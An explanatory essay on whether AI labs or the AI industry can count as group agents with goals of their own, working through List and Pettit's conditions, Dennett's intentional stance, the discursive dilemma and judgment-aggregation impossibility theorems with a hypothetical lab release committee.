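# When an AI lab or the AI industry counts as an agent with goals of its own

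## What it takes for a group to be an agent

Group agency is the capacity of an organised collection of people to form goals and act on them as a single agent, beyond what the members want and do individually. Philosophers, lawyers and social scientists have argued about it for decades, mostly with business corporations, courts and states in mind. AI labs and the AI industry are new cases. People say that a lab wants to be the first to build a machine as capable as a human, or that the industry is determined to grow whatever anyone thinks of it. Such statements might describe the goal of a real agent, or they might be shorthand for what some executives and investors want. Which is right affects how well anyone can predict a lab's conduct and whom to hold accountable for it.

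Three entities might have this kind of agency. An AI lab is a company, or a division of one, made up of its directors, managers and staff and the procedures they use to make decisions. A lab-plus-model system is the lab and the AI models that do part of its work and inform its decisions. The AI development ecosystem is all the competing labs and their suppliers, investors, customers and governments, taken as one system.

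These candidates differ in how organised they are. A lab has a chief executive and a board, but nobody runs the ecosystem. The lab-plus-model system is harder to classify, because models do some of what employees do without being employees. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) describes groups of AI agents as a "partial organizational analogue". Such groups divide work into roles, coordinate partial outputs, develop routines and produce results that no single agent's answer explains. But an AI agent that reviews the work of others does not belong to a profession, and one that manages others has no social authority over them.

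### Three conditions for agency

Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, restates a test that he and his fellow philosopher Philip Pettit set out in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. An intentional agent is an entity, within some environment, that meets at least these conditions:

- It has representational states, which encode how things are (its "beliefs").
- It has motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be (its "desires" or "goals").
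- It can interact with its environment on the basis of these states, so as to pursue the goals in line with the beliefs.

A person's desire for tea and their belief that there is tea in the kitchen together explain why they go there.

The example of an agent in List and Pettit's book is a robot in a room with some cylinders. The robot sets upright any cylinder lying on its side, and does so again if somebody knocks one over. It has a state that varies with the position of the cylinders, a standing tendency to bring them all upright, and the machinery to do it. It therefore meets the conditions for agency. These conditions are evidently easy to meet, since they don't require language, feeling, or a mind much like a human one.

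A firm also seems to qualify. The accounts, forecasts and reports that its managers accept as a basis for decisions serve as its picture of its surroundings. Its targets and budgets serve as its goals, and it acts through people who sign contracts and spend money in its name. A firm that comes to treat a foreign market as profitable and then opens an office there follows the same pattern as the tea example. Deciding whether the beliefs and goals belong to the firm itself or only to its managers requires further argument. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment do not qualify. Each has beliefs and a destination, but the collection has neither, and treating it as an agent would explain nothing that the separate errands don't already explain.

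List allows for deep and lasting power struggles inside a group agent, provided that an outside observer still needs to treat the group as an agent to explain what it does overall. A lab whose researchers quarrel about how fast to go could therefore still qualify. Pettit (2023) has since distinguished five elements of group agency: flexibility of purpose, the acquiescence of individuals, the authorising of a voice for the group, the construction of that voice, and a capacity for commitment. These elements make it harder to count the wider ecosystem of the AI industry, its governments and its customers as an agent, because no one has the authority to speak for it and bind it by contract, as some people in a lab do.

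### Predicting a system by treating it as an agent

We can't observe a company's beliefs directly, so we need another way to tell whether it meets the conditions. Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes three ways a person playing chess against a computer could predict its next move. The player could take the physical stance and trace the machine's physical state through every circuit, which would work in principle but is hopeless in practice. The player could instead take the design stance, using knowledge of the program and assuming that it runs as designed, but Dennett thought the best chess computers were already too complex for this, even for their own designers. The regular option left is the intentional stance, in which the player works out the most rational move, given the aims of chess and the information the computer has, and expects the computer to make it.

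Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, set out the idea as a method for predicting a system's behaviour. The predictor treats the system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then works out which desires it ought to have. The prediction is that the system will act on those beliefs to further those desires. Dennett held that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" is a believer in the fullest sense.

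The intentional stance can be applied to anything, but Dennett argues that it adds nothing when we could already make the same predictions without it. A lecturer could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and could then correctly predict that it will not move. But everyone already knew that, and the lecturer chose the beliefs and desires to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, the stance yields predictions that nobody could in practice get by other means. Lightning is a case in between. An electrician once told Dennett that it always wants to find the best way to ground but can be tricked into taking a worse one, which was useful advice for protecting a water pump but a poor reason to credit lightning with a mind. Someone who sees the AI industry buy computing power and concludes that the industry wants computing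 power has so far only redescribed what it does, as the lecturer did with the lectern. The ascribed goal has to help predict something that a plain trend line would not.

Dennett also held that agency doesn't depend on the observer. An observer is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact. Martians who could calculate the path of every particle on Wall Street could predict each movement of a stockbroker's fingers. They would still miss something if they failed to notice that countless other movements, by other people, would also have counted as ordering 500 shares of General Motors and would have had the same effect on the market.

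### Outward behaviour or inner organisation

Some philosophers of group agency, following Dennett, are interpretivists. They hold that a group has certain beliefs and goals if and only if an ideal observer who knew all its outward behaviour could successfully predict that behaviour by ascribing them to it. Functionalists require more than this, because they take a belief to be an inner state with a particular causal role. The belief that it is raining, for instance, responds to signs of rain and, combined with a desire to stay dry, leads its owner to carry an umbrella. Something inside the system must play this role, whether neurons, silicon or interactions among committee members.

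Critics usually object that interpretivists find too many agents. Ascribing to humanity an intention to heat the planet helps predict a fair amount of what it does, but humanity surely has no such intention. List and Pettit can reply that they require a group agent to be rational, meaning that its attitudes must track the facts and cohere with one another, and its actions must follow from them. Humanity also closes coal plants, which fits badly with a desire for warming. The AI development ecosystem has the same difficulty counting as an agent. A desire to build AI as fast as possible would only partly fit its conduct, because governments within it subsidise chip factories but also restrict chip exports.

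David Strohmaier, who sides with the functionalists, gives a counterexample that this reply does not resolve. A philosophy department chooses its committee members by lot, and by chance the teaching committee and the public engagement committee end up with the same five people. They are still two groups with different duties, but anything the five do towards the outside world is equally the outward behaviour of both. Suppose the teaching committee decides on a prank, and its members hide alarm clocks to disrupt lectures. Their behaviour in hiding the clocks doesn't show which committee intended the prank. An interpretivist can answer that the committees still differ in their dispositions, since the teaching committee would admit to the prank if questioned.

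Strohmaier then changes the case to rule out that answer. Each committee can now dissolve itself or the other just by intending to. At a joint session, a member announces that if a coin lands heads, each committee intends to end itself, and if it lands tails, each intends to end the other. The coin lands heads, and both committees cease to exist. Questioning the committees beforehand could not have revealed the result, and afterwards there is no committee left to question. The five people still know which intention each committee formed because they saw the coin land. Unlike an interpretivist who looks only at outward behaviour, a functionalist can use what happened inside the meeting.

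The example is contrived, and an interpretivist could resist it. They could count the members' deliberations as behaviour of the group, though their view would then be hard to tell apart from functionalism. Or they could accept that there is no fact about which committee intended what, much as Dennett accepts that there may be no fact about exactly what a self-deceived person believes. Strohmaier objects that everything looks determinate to the members. That doesn't seem decisive, since the members witnessed a sentence and a coin toss, and the dispute is about whether these amount to an intention of the committee. The basic set-up is ordinary, though. A parent company and its subsidiary can have the same directors, and the minutes may then be the only way to tell which company made a decision.

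In practice the two camps are closer than the example suggests. Dennett asks what it would take to turn a thermostat into something with real beliefs about heat. The simple device could just as well control the water level in a tank, so its states are hardly about temperature. If it gains eyes to spot shivering occupants, enough geography to expect cold in Winnipeg in December, and the ability to choose and buy its own fuel, its insides become far more complicated and it can no longer control anything but a heating system. A system that is predictable in such rich ways needs complex inner organisation, so even someone who starts from prediction alone ends up requiring it.

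List combines both ideas. Strohmaier classes List and Pettit as interpretivists based on their book, but List's 2021 paper treats successful interpretation as good evidence that a system meets the three conditions, not as what agency consists in. This view suits the AI cases best. It lets a lab's releases, hiring and chip purchases count as evidence of a goal, and it gives a reason to examine the internal forecasts and decision rules that would have to represent that goal. It also allows that an ecosystem could look goal-directed from a distance even though nothing inside it represents a goal.

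### Acting together without a further agent

Many outcomes produced by large numbers of people involve no group agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* discusses an example from the philosopher John Searle, in which people scattered around a park each run to a central shelter when it starts to rain. The crowd that forms there results from separate decisions. If the same people made the same movements as dancers performing a piece written for the park, they would be doing something together. The two cases differ because each dancer intends to run as part of what "we" are doing.

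The dancers exercise shared agency, which most accounts explain entirely in terms of the individuals. Michael Bratman analyses it as a set of ordinary intentions that fit together. If two people both intend that they paint the house, but one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple, they do not yet share an intention. They must also intend that their plans mesh. Margaret Gilbert requires that the participants openly express their readiness for a joint commitment, which no one may then drop without the others' agreement. List likewise attributes the agency to the individuals when workers strike or villagers cooperate to provide a public good. If several AI labs agreed on a common safety test and ran it together, they would be acting jointly, but this would not require an industry-wide agent.

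Intending a good overall result is not enough even for shared agency. Searle imagines a class of business school graduates who have all read Adam Smith and believe that selfishness serves humanity best, so each sets out to get rich. Each intends to do a part in helping humanity, but they do not act collectively. AI companies would resemble these graduates if they raced one another, each convinced that competition will spread the technology's benefits.

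A group agent, by contrast, can have members who do not care about its goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a graduate student in the United States who works on rocket technology because the government has funded physics to beat the Soviet Union in space. The student wants a career and a way to pay the mortgage, and has no interest in the space race. If the United States is an agent with the goal of winning, the student is part of that agent without sharing its goal. An engineer at an AI lab may likewise be part of the lab without sharing its mission, so surveys of what employees want are not enough to establish what the lab wants.

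Moral responsibility requires more than agency. A dog or the cylinder robot can be an intentional agent, but neither can judge whether its choices are right or wrong. List counts that ability among the conditions for holding anyone responsible, along with adequate knowledge and control.

Whether a group agent is conscious is a separate question. Dennett stressed in 1971 that a chess player can treat the computer as an intentional system without deciding whether it is conscious or a moral agent. List's conditions don't mention consciousness either, so calling a company an agent doesn't imply that it has experiences. Some critics reject this separation. The philosopher Manuel Velasquez holds that only beings with conscious minds literally have intentions, and that anything else has them only in an "as-if" sense.

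### Collective, legal and moral agency

The law already treats companies as agents, which complicates the question of when a group is one. In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Willem Fourie (2026) distinguishes senses of agency by whether the agency is legal or moral, whether the agent is an individual or a collective, and whether the agent is human or non-human. These distinctions combine in eight ways, which Fourie sorts by how widely people accept them.

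| Bearer | Kind of agency | Example | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual human | Moral | An adult | Conventional |
| Individual human | Legal | A legally competent adult | Conventional |
| Non-human collective | Legal | A corporation or a state | Conventional |
| Human collective | Moral | A nation or a people | Contested |
| Human collective | Legal | A people facing claims for reparation | Contested |
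| Non-human collective | Moral | A corporation with moral duties | Contested |
| Individual non-human | Legal | An animal or an AI system | Controversial |
| Individual non-human | Moral | An AI system as a moral agent | Controversial |

A corporation is conventionally a legal agent, since it owns property, makes contracts, and can sue and be sued in its own name, but whether it is also a moral agent is disputed. Those who accept collective moral debts may think a people owes one even if there is no settled legal form in which to owe it. Even in law, having a status is different from being able to act on it. Fourie defines legal agency as the ability of legal persons to create, alter or extinguish rights and duties through their actions, and a newborn baby is a legal person who largely lacks that ability.

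The typology has no category for agency that is neither legal nor moral, such as the cylinder robot's. List defines intentional agency first and adds the moral requirements afterwards, though Fourie reads List as concerned mainly with moral agency. The gap in the typology matters for AI companies because legal standing and goal-directedness can each occur without the other. A shell company that exists only to hold one owner's assets is a legal agent but may have no goals apart from the owner's. A well-organised criminal gang may meet all of List's conditions without any legal standing. Incorporation therefore does not settle whether an AI lab has goals of its own, and the AI development ecosystem cannot be assumed to lack goals just because nobody can sue it.

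## The case that organised groups have goals of their own

Realists about group agency accept that talk of what a company wants is often shorthand for what its managers or shareholders want, but they think this reading fails for some groups. They have two main arguments. One starts from how social scientists explain what firms and states do. The other uses results about voting to explain how a group could come to hold a view that most of its members reject.

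### The argument from explanation

List sets out the argument from explanation in two premises and a conclusion:

- Premise 1: We cannot make sense of how certain organised collectives behave unless we ascribe intentional agency to them.
- Premise 2: If we must ascribe a property to something in order to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional justification for assuming that it really has the property.
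- Conclusion: We have a provisional justification for assuming that these collectives really are intentional agents.

The evidence for premise 1 is how social scientists work. Economists apply the same model of rational choice to firms as to people, and List suggests that a profit-maximising firm may fit the model better than any human does. Scholars of international relations have often modelled the Cold War as a game between two players, the United States and the Soviet Union. Premise 2 comes from a general view of how to decide what exists, which is to believe in whatever our best theories can't do without. Physicists need gravity and electromagnetic fields to explain some phenomena, so we take both to be real. The justification is provisional because somebody may find a special reason to doubt the theory or replace it with a better one.

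The argument applies only to collectives whose behaviour we can't otherwise explain. List's examples are firms and states, so an AI lab qualifies if firms do, while strikers and crowds of pedestrians do not. The argument does not give the same support for treating the AI industry as an agent. An economist who models competition between labs as a game assigns goals to each lab and derives the industry's behaviour from how the labs interact, without treating the industry itself as a player.

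Premise 1 is harder to defend. The economists' habit shows that the model is useful, but not that it is indispensable. Astronomers can treat a planet as a single point when they calculate its orbit, but this doesn't show that planets have no size. Perhaps the theory of the firm is a similar simplification, and a longer account of managers, contracts and incentives would explain everything the theory explains. Realists therefore need a reason to think that an account of what the members want and believe would miss something about the group.

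List's *Three kinds of collective attitudes* distinguishes three things that people may mean when they say that a group believes something. An aggregate attitude is a summary of the members' attitudes, such as the majority opinion in a poll of AI researchers. A common attitude is one that every member holds, with a shared awareness that they all hold it. A corporate attitude belongs to the group as an agent in its own right, and only this kind requires that a group agent exists.

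It doesn't matter much if aggregate attitudes, such as the majority opinions in a poll, contradict each other, because the people polled don't have to act together. Contradictions are more of a problem for a group that has to act on its judgments.

### A committee that contradicts itself

Suppose three people, A, B and C, sit on a lab's release committee. The lab's policy is to release a model if and only if it has passed its danger tests and has adequate safeguards. The members have read the same reports but disagree about them.

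| | Danger tests passed? | Safeguards adequate? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's answer on release follows from the policy and their other two answers. But if the committee takes a majority vote on each question, it concludes that the model passed the tests, that the safeguards are adequate, and that the lab should not release the model. Together, these conclusions contradict a policy that all three members accept, a problem known as the discursive dilemma.

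The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described a version of this problem in 1986, for courts with several judges. In their example, a defendant is liable for breach of contract only if there was a contract that ruled out a certain action and the defendant did it. The judges can split so that a majority votes to clear the defendant, even though one majority finds that there was such a contract and another finds that the defendant did the action. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List 2009) notes that Vacca published a similar example in 1921. Pettit and others later saw that the problem is not specific to law.

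*Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives a more extreme case. Three employees who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would be effective and each of them could bear the loss of pay. Each employee doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice, but every condition still gets two votes out of three. If they decide by their votes on the conditions, the company will do something that nobody in it supports.

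The dilemma can arise even when a group votes on the questions at separate meetings. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending, and must decide in September whether to cut spending elsewhere. Pettit (2003) argues in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* that the dilemma will arise for any group that openly declares purposes. A lab risks the same dilemma whenever it publishes conditions for releasing a model, records that a model has met them, and only later votes on the release.

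Majority voting can produce inconsistent group judgments exactly when the questions before the group give rise to a minimally inconsistent set of three or more propositions. A set is minimally inconsistent if its members cannot all be true together, but removing any one of them would make the rest consistent. For the release committee, given its policy, the set is "the model passed", "the safeguards are adequate" and "do not release". A single yes-or-no question carries no such risk, and neither do several unrelated questions.

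### The List-Pettit theorem

A cleverer voting rule might seem to be the remedy. List and Pettit proved that no rule of a very broad kind will do. They define an aggregation rule as a function that takes in every member's complete set of judgments and returns one set of judgments for the group. Then they ask for a rule that meets four conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of members' judgments, provided that each member's own judgments are complete and consistent.
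- Collective rationality: the group's judgments are also complete and consistent. On every question the group accepts either the proposition or its negation, and it accepts whatever its other judgments imply.
- Anonymity: if the members swap their sets of judgments with one another, the result stays the same, so nobody's opinion has special weight.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that same proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

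Majority voting meets all of these conditions except collective rationality. The theorem is that no aggregation rule meets all four if the agenda, meaning the set of propositions under consideration, contains two independent propositions P and Q along with "P and Q", "P or Q" or "if P then Q". In the release committee, "release" counts as "P and Q" because the policy makes it equivalent to the two release conditions taken together.

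The committee's own votes show why the conditions clash. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that propositions with equally many supporters must get the same treatment. Three propositions have exactly two supporters each: "the model passed" (A and B), "the safeguards are adequate" (A and C) and "do not release" (B and C). The committee must therefore accept all three or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts its policy. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept that the model failed, that the safeguards are inadequate and that the lab should release the model, which also contradicts the policy.

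This reasoning doesn't depend on majority voting, so it also rules out rules that require two-thirds support or let a minority prevail. The proof extends to any larger odd number of members by adding them in pairs, one who answers yes to everything and one who answers no to everything. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three propositions, so all three still have equal support. The proof is shorter for an even number of members. If they split evenly on release, the rule has to treat "release" and "do not release" alike, so it accepts both or neither.

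### Stronger versions of the theorem

Dropping anonymity gains little, though it would suit companies, which don't usually give everybody an equal say. In *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2005) kept universal domain, collective rationality and systematicity, and proved that for a wide range of agendas, including the committee's, every remaining rule is a dictatorship or an inverse dictatorship. In a dictatorship, one fixed person's judgments always become the group's. In an inverse dictatorship, the group always accepts the opposite of what one fixed person accepts. The release committee could not use an inverse dictatorship, because the opposite of B's judgments is inconsistent: the model failed its tests, its safeguards are adequate and the lab should release it.

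Dietrich and List also weakened systematicity. Their independence condition still makes the group's judgment on a proposition depend only on members' judgments on that proposition, but it allows different rules for different propositions. A committee could, for example, settle the test results by majority and require unanimity for release. They added a unanimity principle, under which the group accepts whatever all its members accept. Again, only dictatorships satisfy all the conditions. The conditions closely match those of Kenneth Arrow's theorem on combining preferences, which Dietrich and List derived from their own result. The List-Pettit theorem is less close to Arrow's, and List and Pettit (2004), in a companion paper also titled *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, found that neither theorem is a straightforward corollary of the other.

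The Arrow-like result requires a more tightly connected agenda, in which a chain of conditional entailments leads from any proposition to any other. Dietrich and List (2013) point out in *Propositionwise judgment aggregation* that many agendas in the literature don't meet this condition, including a standard example of the discursive dilemma. The release committee's agenda doesn't meet it either, so the committee can use a rule that is neither dictatorial nor inconsistent. It can require unanimity for every "yes" and otherwise answer "no". All three members favour release exactly when all three think that the model passed and that the safeguards are adequate, so the committee's three answers are always consistent. The rule treats the members equally, but it violates systematicity because a single vote is enough for "no" while "yes" takes all three. A cautious lab might want this rule if it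 accepts that any one member can block every release.

Theorists are still finding agendas that make judgments hard to aggregate. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) proves an Arrow-type impossibility for modal judgments, such as judgments about what is possible or necessary. The questions it considers are built from a single basic proposition by applying one modal operator repeatedly, so the connections that make aggregation hard don't have to come from separate matters of fact, such as test results and safeguards.

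### Ways out and what they cost

A group can still reach consistent judgments if it gives up one of the four conditions. It can give up universal domain if its members' opinions have enough structure. List calls judgments unidimensionally aligned when the members can stand in a line such that, for each proposition, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it. This condition is similar but not equivalent to single-peakedness in the theory of preferences, where each voter has a favourite point on a common scale and likes options less the further they are from it.

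A, B and C cannot form such a line. Each is alone on one question: only A favours release, only B thinks the safeguards inadequate, and only C thinks the model failed. Each would therefore have to stand at an end, and a line has only two. If C also came to think the safeguards inadequate, the order A, B, C would work, and the majority would agree with B, the middle member, on every question. The same is true of any group with an odd number of members who can form such a line, so the majority's judgments are consistent because the middle member's are. Deliberation may produce such an order, but a lab can't count on it, especially when the evidence about a model is mixed.

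A group can also give up completeness and accept a proposition only if a large enough supermajority supports it. With *k* propositions to vote on, counting a proposition and its negation as one, List and Pettit report that a threshold above (*k* − 1)/*k* guarantees consistency. In a later refinement, *k* is the size of the largest minimally inconsistent set, which may be much smaller than the whole agenda. For the release committee, *k* is 3 under either definition, so a proposition needs more than two-thirds of the votes. This guarantees consistency because any three groups that each contain more than two-thirds of the members must have someone in common. If the committee accepted all three propositions in an inconsistent set, that person would have to accept all three, but each member is assumed to be consistent.

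Requiring more than two-thirds agreement can produce stalemate. The three-person committee would need unanimity, so it would reach no judgment on any of its questions, including whether to release the model. Larger bodies can also fail to accept what their own judgments imply. Suppose that 67 people out of 100 think the model passed, 67 think the safeguards adequate, and only 34 think both and so favour release. The body accepts both conditions, but it has no view on release, because the 66 opponents fall just short of the threshold. If it adopted a rule of accepting whatever its judgments imply, it would release the model against the wishes of 66 of its 100 members.

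Giving some members more weight doesn't help unless one of them gets complete control. Suppose A has two votes and the others one each. The committee finds by three votes to one that the model passed, and by the same margin that the safeguards are adequate, but it ties two to two on release. Giving A the casting vote as well removes the contradiction, but then A can never lose a vote and is a dictator in the technical sense. List and Pettit think it more realistic to let someone decide only when the group's judgments conflict, subject to appeal. They see something like this in corporations, whose directors have implicit authority to keep the company's position coherent and may face a shareholder revolt if they use it badly. This kind of arrangement departs from systematicity as well as anonymity.

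List thinks the most compelling way out is arguably to relax systematicity, in particular its independence requirement. In premise-based voting, the committee votes on the tests and the safeguards, then applies the policy to the results and releases the model. In conclusion-based voting, it votes only on release and withholds the model. It then has no collective view on the tests or the safeguards, so it can't tell the developers which of them to fix.

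Premise-based voting gives the committee reasons for its decision, but somebody has to choose what counts as a premise. The committee could just as well vote on the tests and then on release. It would find that the model passed and that the lab should not release it, so it would have to infer that the safeguards are inadequate, although two of the three members think they are fine. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore decide whether the lab releases the model. The procedure also gives C, who opposes release, a reason to vote insincerely against the safeguards, and critics of realism emphasise such strategic voting.

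With a distance-based rule, the group doesn't have to rank the questions. It adopts the consistent set of judgments that has the fewest total disagreements with the members' own sets. In the release committee, though, the sets held by A, B and C each produce four disagreements in total, so the committee needs another way to break the three-way tie. List and Pettit also consider letting the group be inconsistent or ignore what its judgments imply, but they reject both options because such judgments could hardly guide action.

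### Why realists welcome an impossibility theorem

The outcomes of the different procedures when A, B and C vote as before show why a theorem about what groups cannot do can be cited in favour of group agents.

| Procedure | Tests passed? | Safeguards adequate? | Release? | Judgment that most members reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on tests and safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes | The lab should release |
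| Vote on tests, then release | Yes | No | No | The safeguards are inadequate |
| Vote on safeguards, then release | No | Yes | No | The model failed its tests |
| Unanimity for each "yes" | No | No | No | The model failed, and the safeguards are inadequate |
| More than two-thirds for any judgment | No view | No view | No view | None |
| Vote on release only | No view | No view | No | None |

Only one set of answers to the three questions agrees with the majority on each, and that set is inconsistent. The committee must therefore contradict itself, leave a question open or accept at least one judgment that two of its three members reject. A group that has to act can't leave many questions open, and Pettit holds that it must "collectivise reason", keeping its own judgments consistent even where this overrides what most members think. Realists conclude that such a group has attitudes of its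 own. In the pay case, a company that votes on the conditions ends up with a commitment that none of its members shares.

In *Group agency and supervenience*, List and Pettit state precisely how a group's attitudes can be autonomous while still depending on its members. One set of facts supervenes on another if the first can't differ unless the second does. Group judgments supervene on individual judgments, so there is nothing mysterious about them. But the group's judgment on a proposition can't always be determined from the members' judgments on that proposition alone. Suppose C switched to B's opinions, and so thought the model had passed but the safeguards were inadequate. Each member would hold the same view on release as before, with one in favour and two against. Yet under premise-based voting the committee would now decide against release, because only A would still think the safeguards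 adequate.

The argument so far concerns beliefs more than goals, but List notes that the formal model allows a second reading, in which accepting a proposition means wanting it to be true. Suppose A wants the lab to be first to market and also to keep to its safety policy, B wants it to be first and would drop the policy, and C wants to keep the policy and doesn't want to be first. Most members then want the lab to be first, most want it to keep to its policy, and most want it not to do both. If the lab settles on a coherent set of goals, at least one of them will go against what most members want. This is the best case for saying that a lab could have a goal of its own, and it requires only a committee with a rule for resolving such conflicts.

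### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't show that any real group has such a rule. A committee may contradict itself, or quietly drop an earlier finding when it becomes inconvenient. Or it may never face the problem. Each of the three members can answer the questions about tests and safeguards in four ways, which gives 64 possible combinations, and majority voting produces a contradiction in only 6 of them. Opinions in a real lab are not spread evenly over the combinations, so the true rate could be higher or lower. When members' opinions fall along a single spectrum, the group's judgments are those of the person in the middle, and the argument for autonomy doesn't apply.

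Whether a given lab has views of its own is an empirical question about how it makes decisions. It matters whether the lab must follow its findings about danger tests and safeguards when deciding on a release, and what happens when executives want a different decision. If a chief executive overrules the committee whenever they disagree, the lab's judgment on release is just the chief executive's. In the formal model, this is a dictatorship, which is consistent but does nothing to support the group's autonomy.

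A coherent set of judgments that somebody computes for a group counts as the group's actual attitudes only if those judgments play a role inside the group and guide what it does. An outsider could survey a thousand AI researchers about tests and safeguards, apply premise-based voting to the answers and announce what the field thinks about releasing a model. List allows that such results may be mere corrections of an aggregate attitude, or attitudes that the group could rationally endorse if it were to act as an agent.

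*How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) objects more directly that List and Pettit's inference is invalid. List and Pettit argue that groups must often believe what few of their members believe, and that a group's belief about one proposition often depends on what members think about others. They conclude that facts about group agents are not readily reducible to facts about individuals, and that nobody can predict the group from facts about its members. This does not follow, because anyone who knows how A, B and C judge the tests and the safeguards, and knows that the committee uses premise-based voting, can work out that it will release the model. They need to look at the members' other opinions as well as their opinions on release, but these are still facts about individuals and the rule they follow.

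That seems right for a committee of three whose votes are public, and it limits how much autonomy the theorem can support. Realists can still reply that an observer may do better with less information. Of the 64 combinations, 16 lead to release under premise-based voting, and in 6 of those most members oppose release. Someone who knows only that the committee has accepted both conditions and that it acts on its conclusions can predict the release without knowing which of the 16 occurred.

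## The case that only individuals are agents

Eliminativists about group agency accept the theorems on voting but deny that a group gets a mind of its own by overriding what most of its members think. They argue that the members usually know the procedure in advance and can vote with its effects in mind. Other critics start from what an intention is, or from how humans came to cooperate, and also conclude that every belief and goal belongs to an individual.

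### Voting with the result in view

Under premise-based voting, the release committee releases the model although B and C both oppose release. B believes that the model passed but that the safeguards are inadequate. If B instead votes that the model failed, which C sincerely believes, they form a majority and the lab withholds the model. C could get the same result by voting that the safeguards are inadequate, and neither of them has to persuade anyone.

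The philosopher Lars Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, argues that in cases like this the members control the outcome and no group mind does. What matters is which question each member cares about most. Someone with outcome-oriented preferences cares most about the decision, here whether to release the model. Someone with reason-oriented preferences cares most about the findings behind it. Moen compares premise-based voting with a procedure in which members vote on everything, but the vote on the conclusion prevails if the votes conflict. For the release committee, the comparison comes out like this:

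| B and C care most about | Votes that decide | How B and C vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Tests and safeguards | B misreports on the tests, C on the safeguards | No release |
| Release | Release | Honestly | No release |
| The findings | Tests and safeguards | Honestly | Release |
| The findings | Release | Both vote for release to protect the finding they support | Release |

The result depends on what B and C care about and is the same under either procedure. List and Pettit argue that a group's judgments are partly its own because two procedures can turn the same individual opinions into different group judgments. Moen argues that this difference disappears once the members respond to the procedure.

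The objection applies to the cases that realists rely on. In 6 of the 64 possible combinations of opinions, a member who opposes release could block it under premise-based voting by misreporting their opinions. These are the same 6 in which majority voting produces contradictory results. In every other case where the lab releases the model, no single opponent could stop it by changing a vote.

But the explanation is weaker when the members vote honestly. If B reports that the model passed and the lab releases it, Moen infers that B cared more about the finding than about the release. By that reasoning, some preference can explain any vote B casts. B may simply have answered the question, perhaps because falsifying a safety finding is grounds for dismissal. In that case the procedure helps explain the release, since the same honest people would have withheld the model if they had voted only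 on release.

Somebody also has to decide what the committee votes on, and that decision can settle whether the lab releases the model. If B decides, Moen treats the result as B's construction, even if B declines on principle to exploit the position. That seems right when B is free to choose the questions. If a published policy fixed them before anyone knew how this model would score, B has no such choice, and the policy's writers could not have known which result it would lead to.

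### Why a better voting rule doesn't solve the problem

In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), Dietrich and List separate the opportunity to manipulate a vote from the incentive to do it. A member has an opportunity if misreporting their judgments would make the group's judgment on some proposition match their own. Whether they also have an incentive depends on what they want.

Dietrich and List proved that a rule working for every combination of complete and consistent individual judgments offers no opportunities for manipulation exactly when it is monotonic and satisfies their independence condition. A rule is monotonic if an extra vote for a proposition never turns the group's acceptance of it into rejection.

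If only votes about the tests affect the finding on the tests, as independence requires, lying about the safeguards can't change that finding. And if extra votes for a finding never count against it, lying about the tests can only push the finding away from what the liar believes. Premise-based voting violates independence, because the judgment on release depends on votes about other questions.

Independence is also the condition that makes it hard for a group to be consistent. Dietrich and List therefore get another impossibility theorem. They require a rule to be free of manipulation, to produce complete and consistent judgments, and to be responsive, meaning that the group's answer to each open question can go either way. If the propositions are connected tightly enough, only dictatorships meet all these requirements.

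The release committee's agenda is connected tightly enough for the result to apply if the members also vote on the release policy. If they treat the policy as fixed, they can avoid the result by requiring unanimity for every "yes". No member, including B, can then make any of the group's answers match their own by misreporting.

Even this escape assumes that members want the group's answers to match their own. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite each proved more generally that if a rule always chooses one winner from at least three possible outcomes, and voters may rank those outcomes in any way, then the rule can be manipulated unless it is a dictatorship. The committee has four consistent sets of answers to choose from, so the theorem applies to it. Suppose A wants the model released but, if the others block it over the safeguards, would rather the lab also redo the tests.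 Under the unanimity rule, A then has a reason to vote that the model failed while believing that it passed.

These theorems show that opportunities for manipulation are very hard to avoid, but not that people take them. List and Pettit suggest that a group could cultivate an ethos in which members approve of honest voting and disapprove of strategic voting. This can only work if members can tell who is misreporting, and it is unlikely to work when most of them like the result. In the release committee, B and C are the majority and both want the model withheld, so only A has a motive to complain. In an AI lab, misreporting may be easier to detect on some questions than on others. Someone who falsely votes that a model failed has to explain away the recorded scores, but it is easier to misreport an opinion about whether safeguards are "adequate".

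Pettit's preferred remedy is deliberation, in which the members learn that their votes conflict, discuss which judgment to give up and vote again. The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen, another realist, holds that members should deliberate from the organisation's point of view rather than their own. Moen replies that the reasoning still takes place in individual minds, and that members use what they have learned about one another's opinions to find the outcome they like best.

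Both descriptions fit some meetings. An engineer who thinks the release policy is foolish but argues for the result it requires is reasoning from the lab's commitments. One can still say that the engineer prefers to follow the policy, but a full explanation must also mention the policy and the engineer's role, and a realist could accept that explanation.

### Findings that nobody believes

A person can believe something without wanting their group to believe it. Dietrich and List imagine the owner of an oil company who accepts that carbon dioxide emissions cause global warming. The owner would still want the group to reject this claim if accepting it would lead to higher taxes on emissions.

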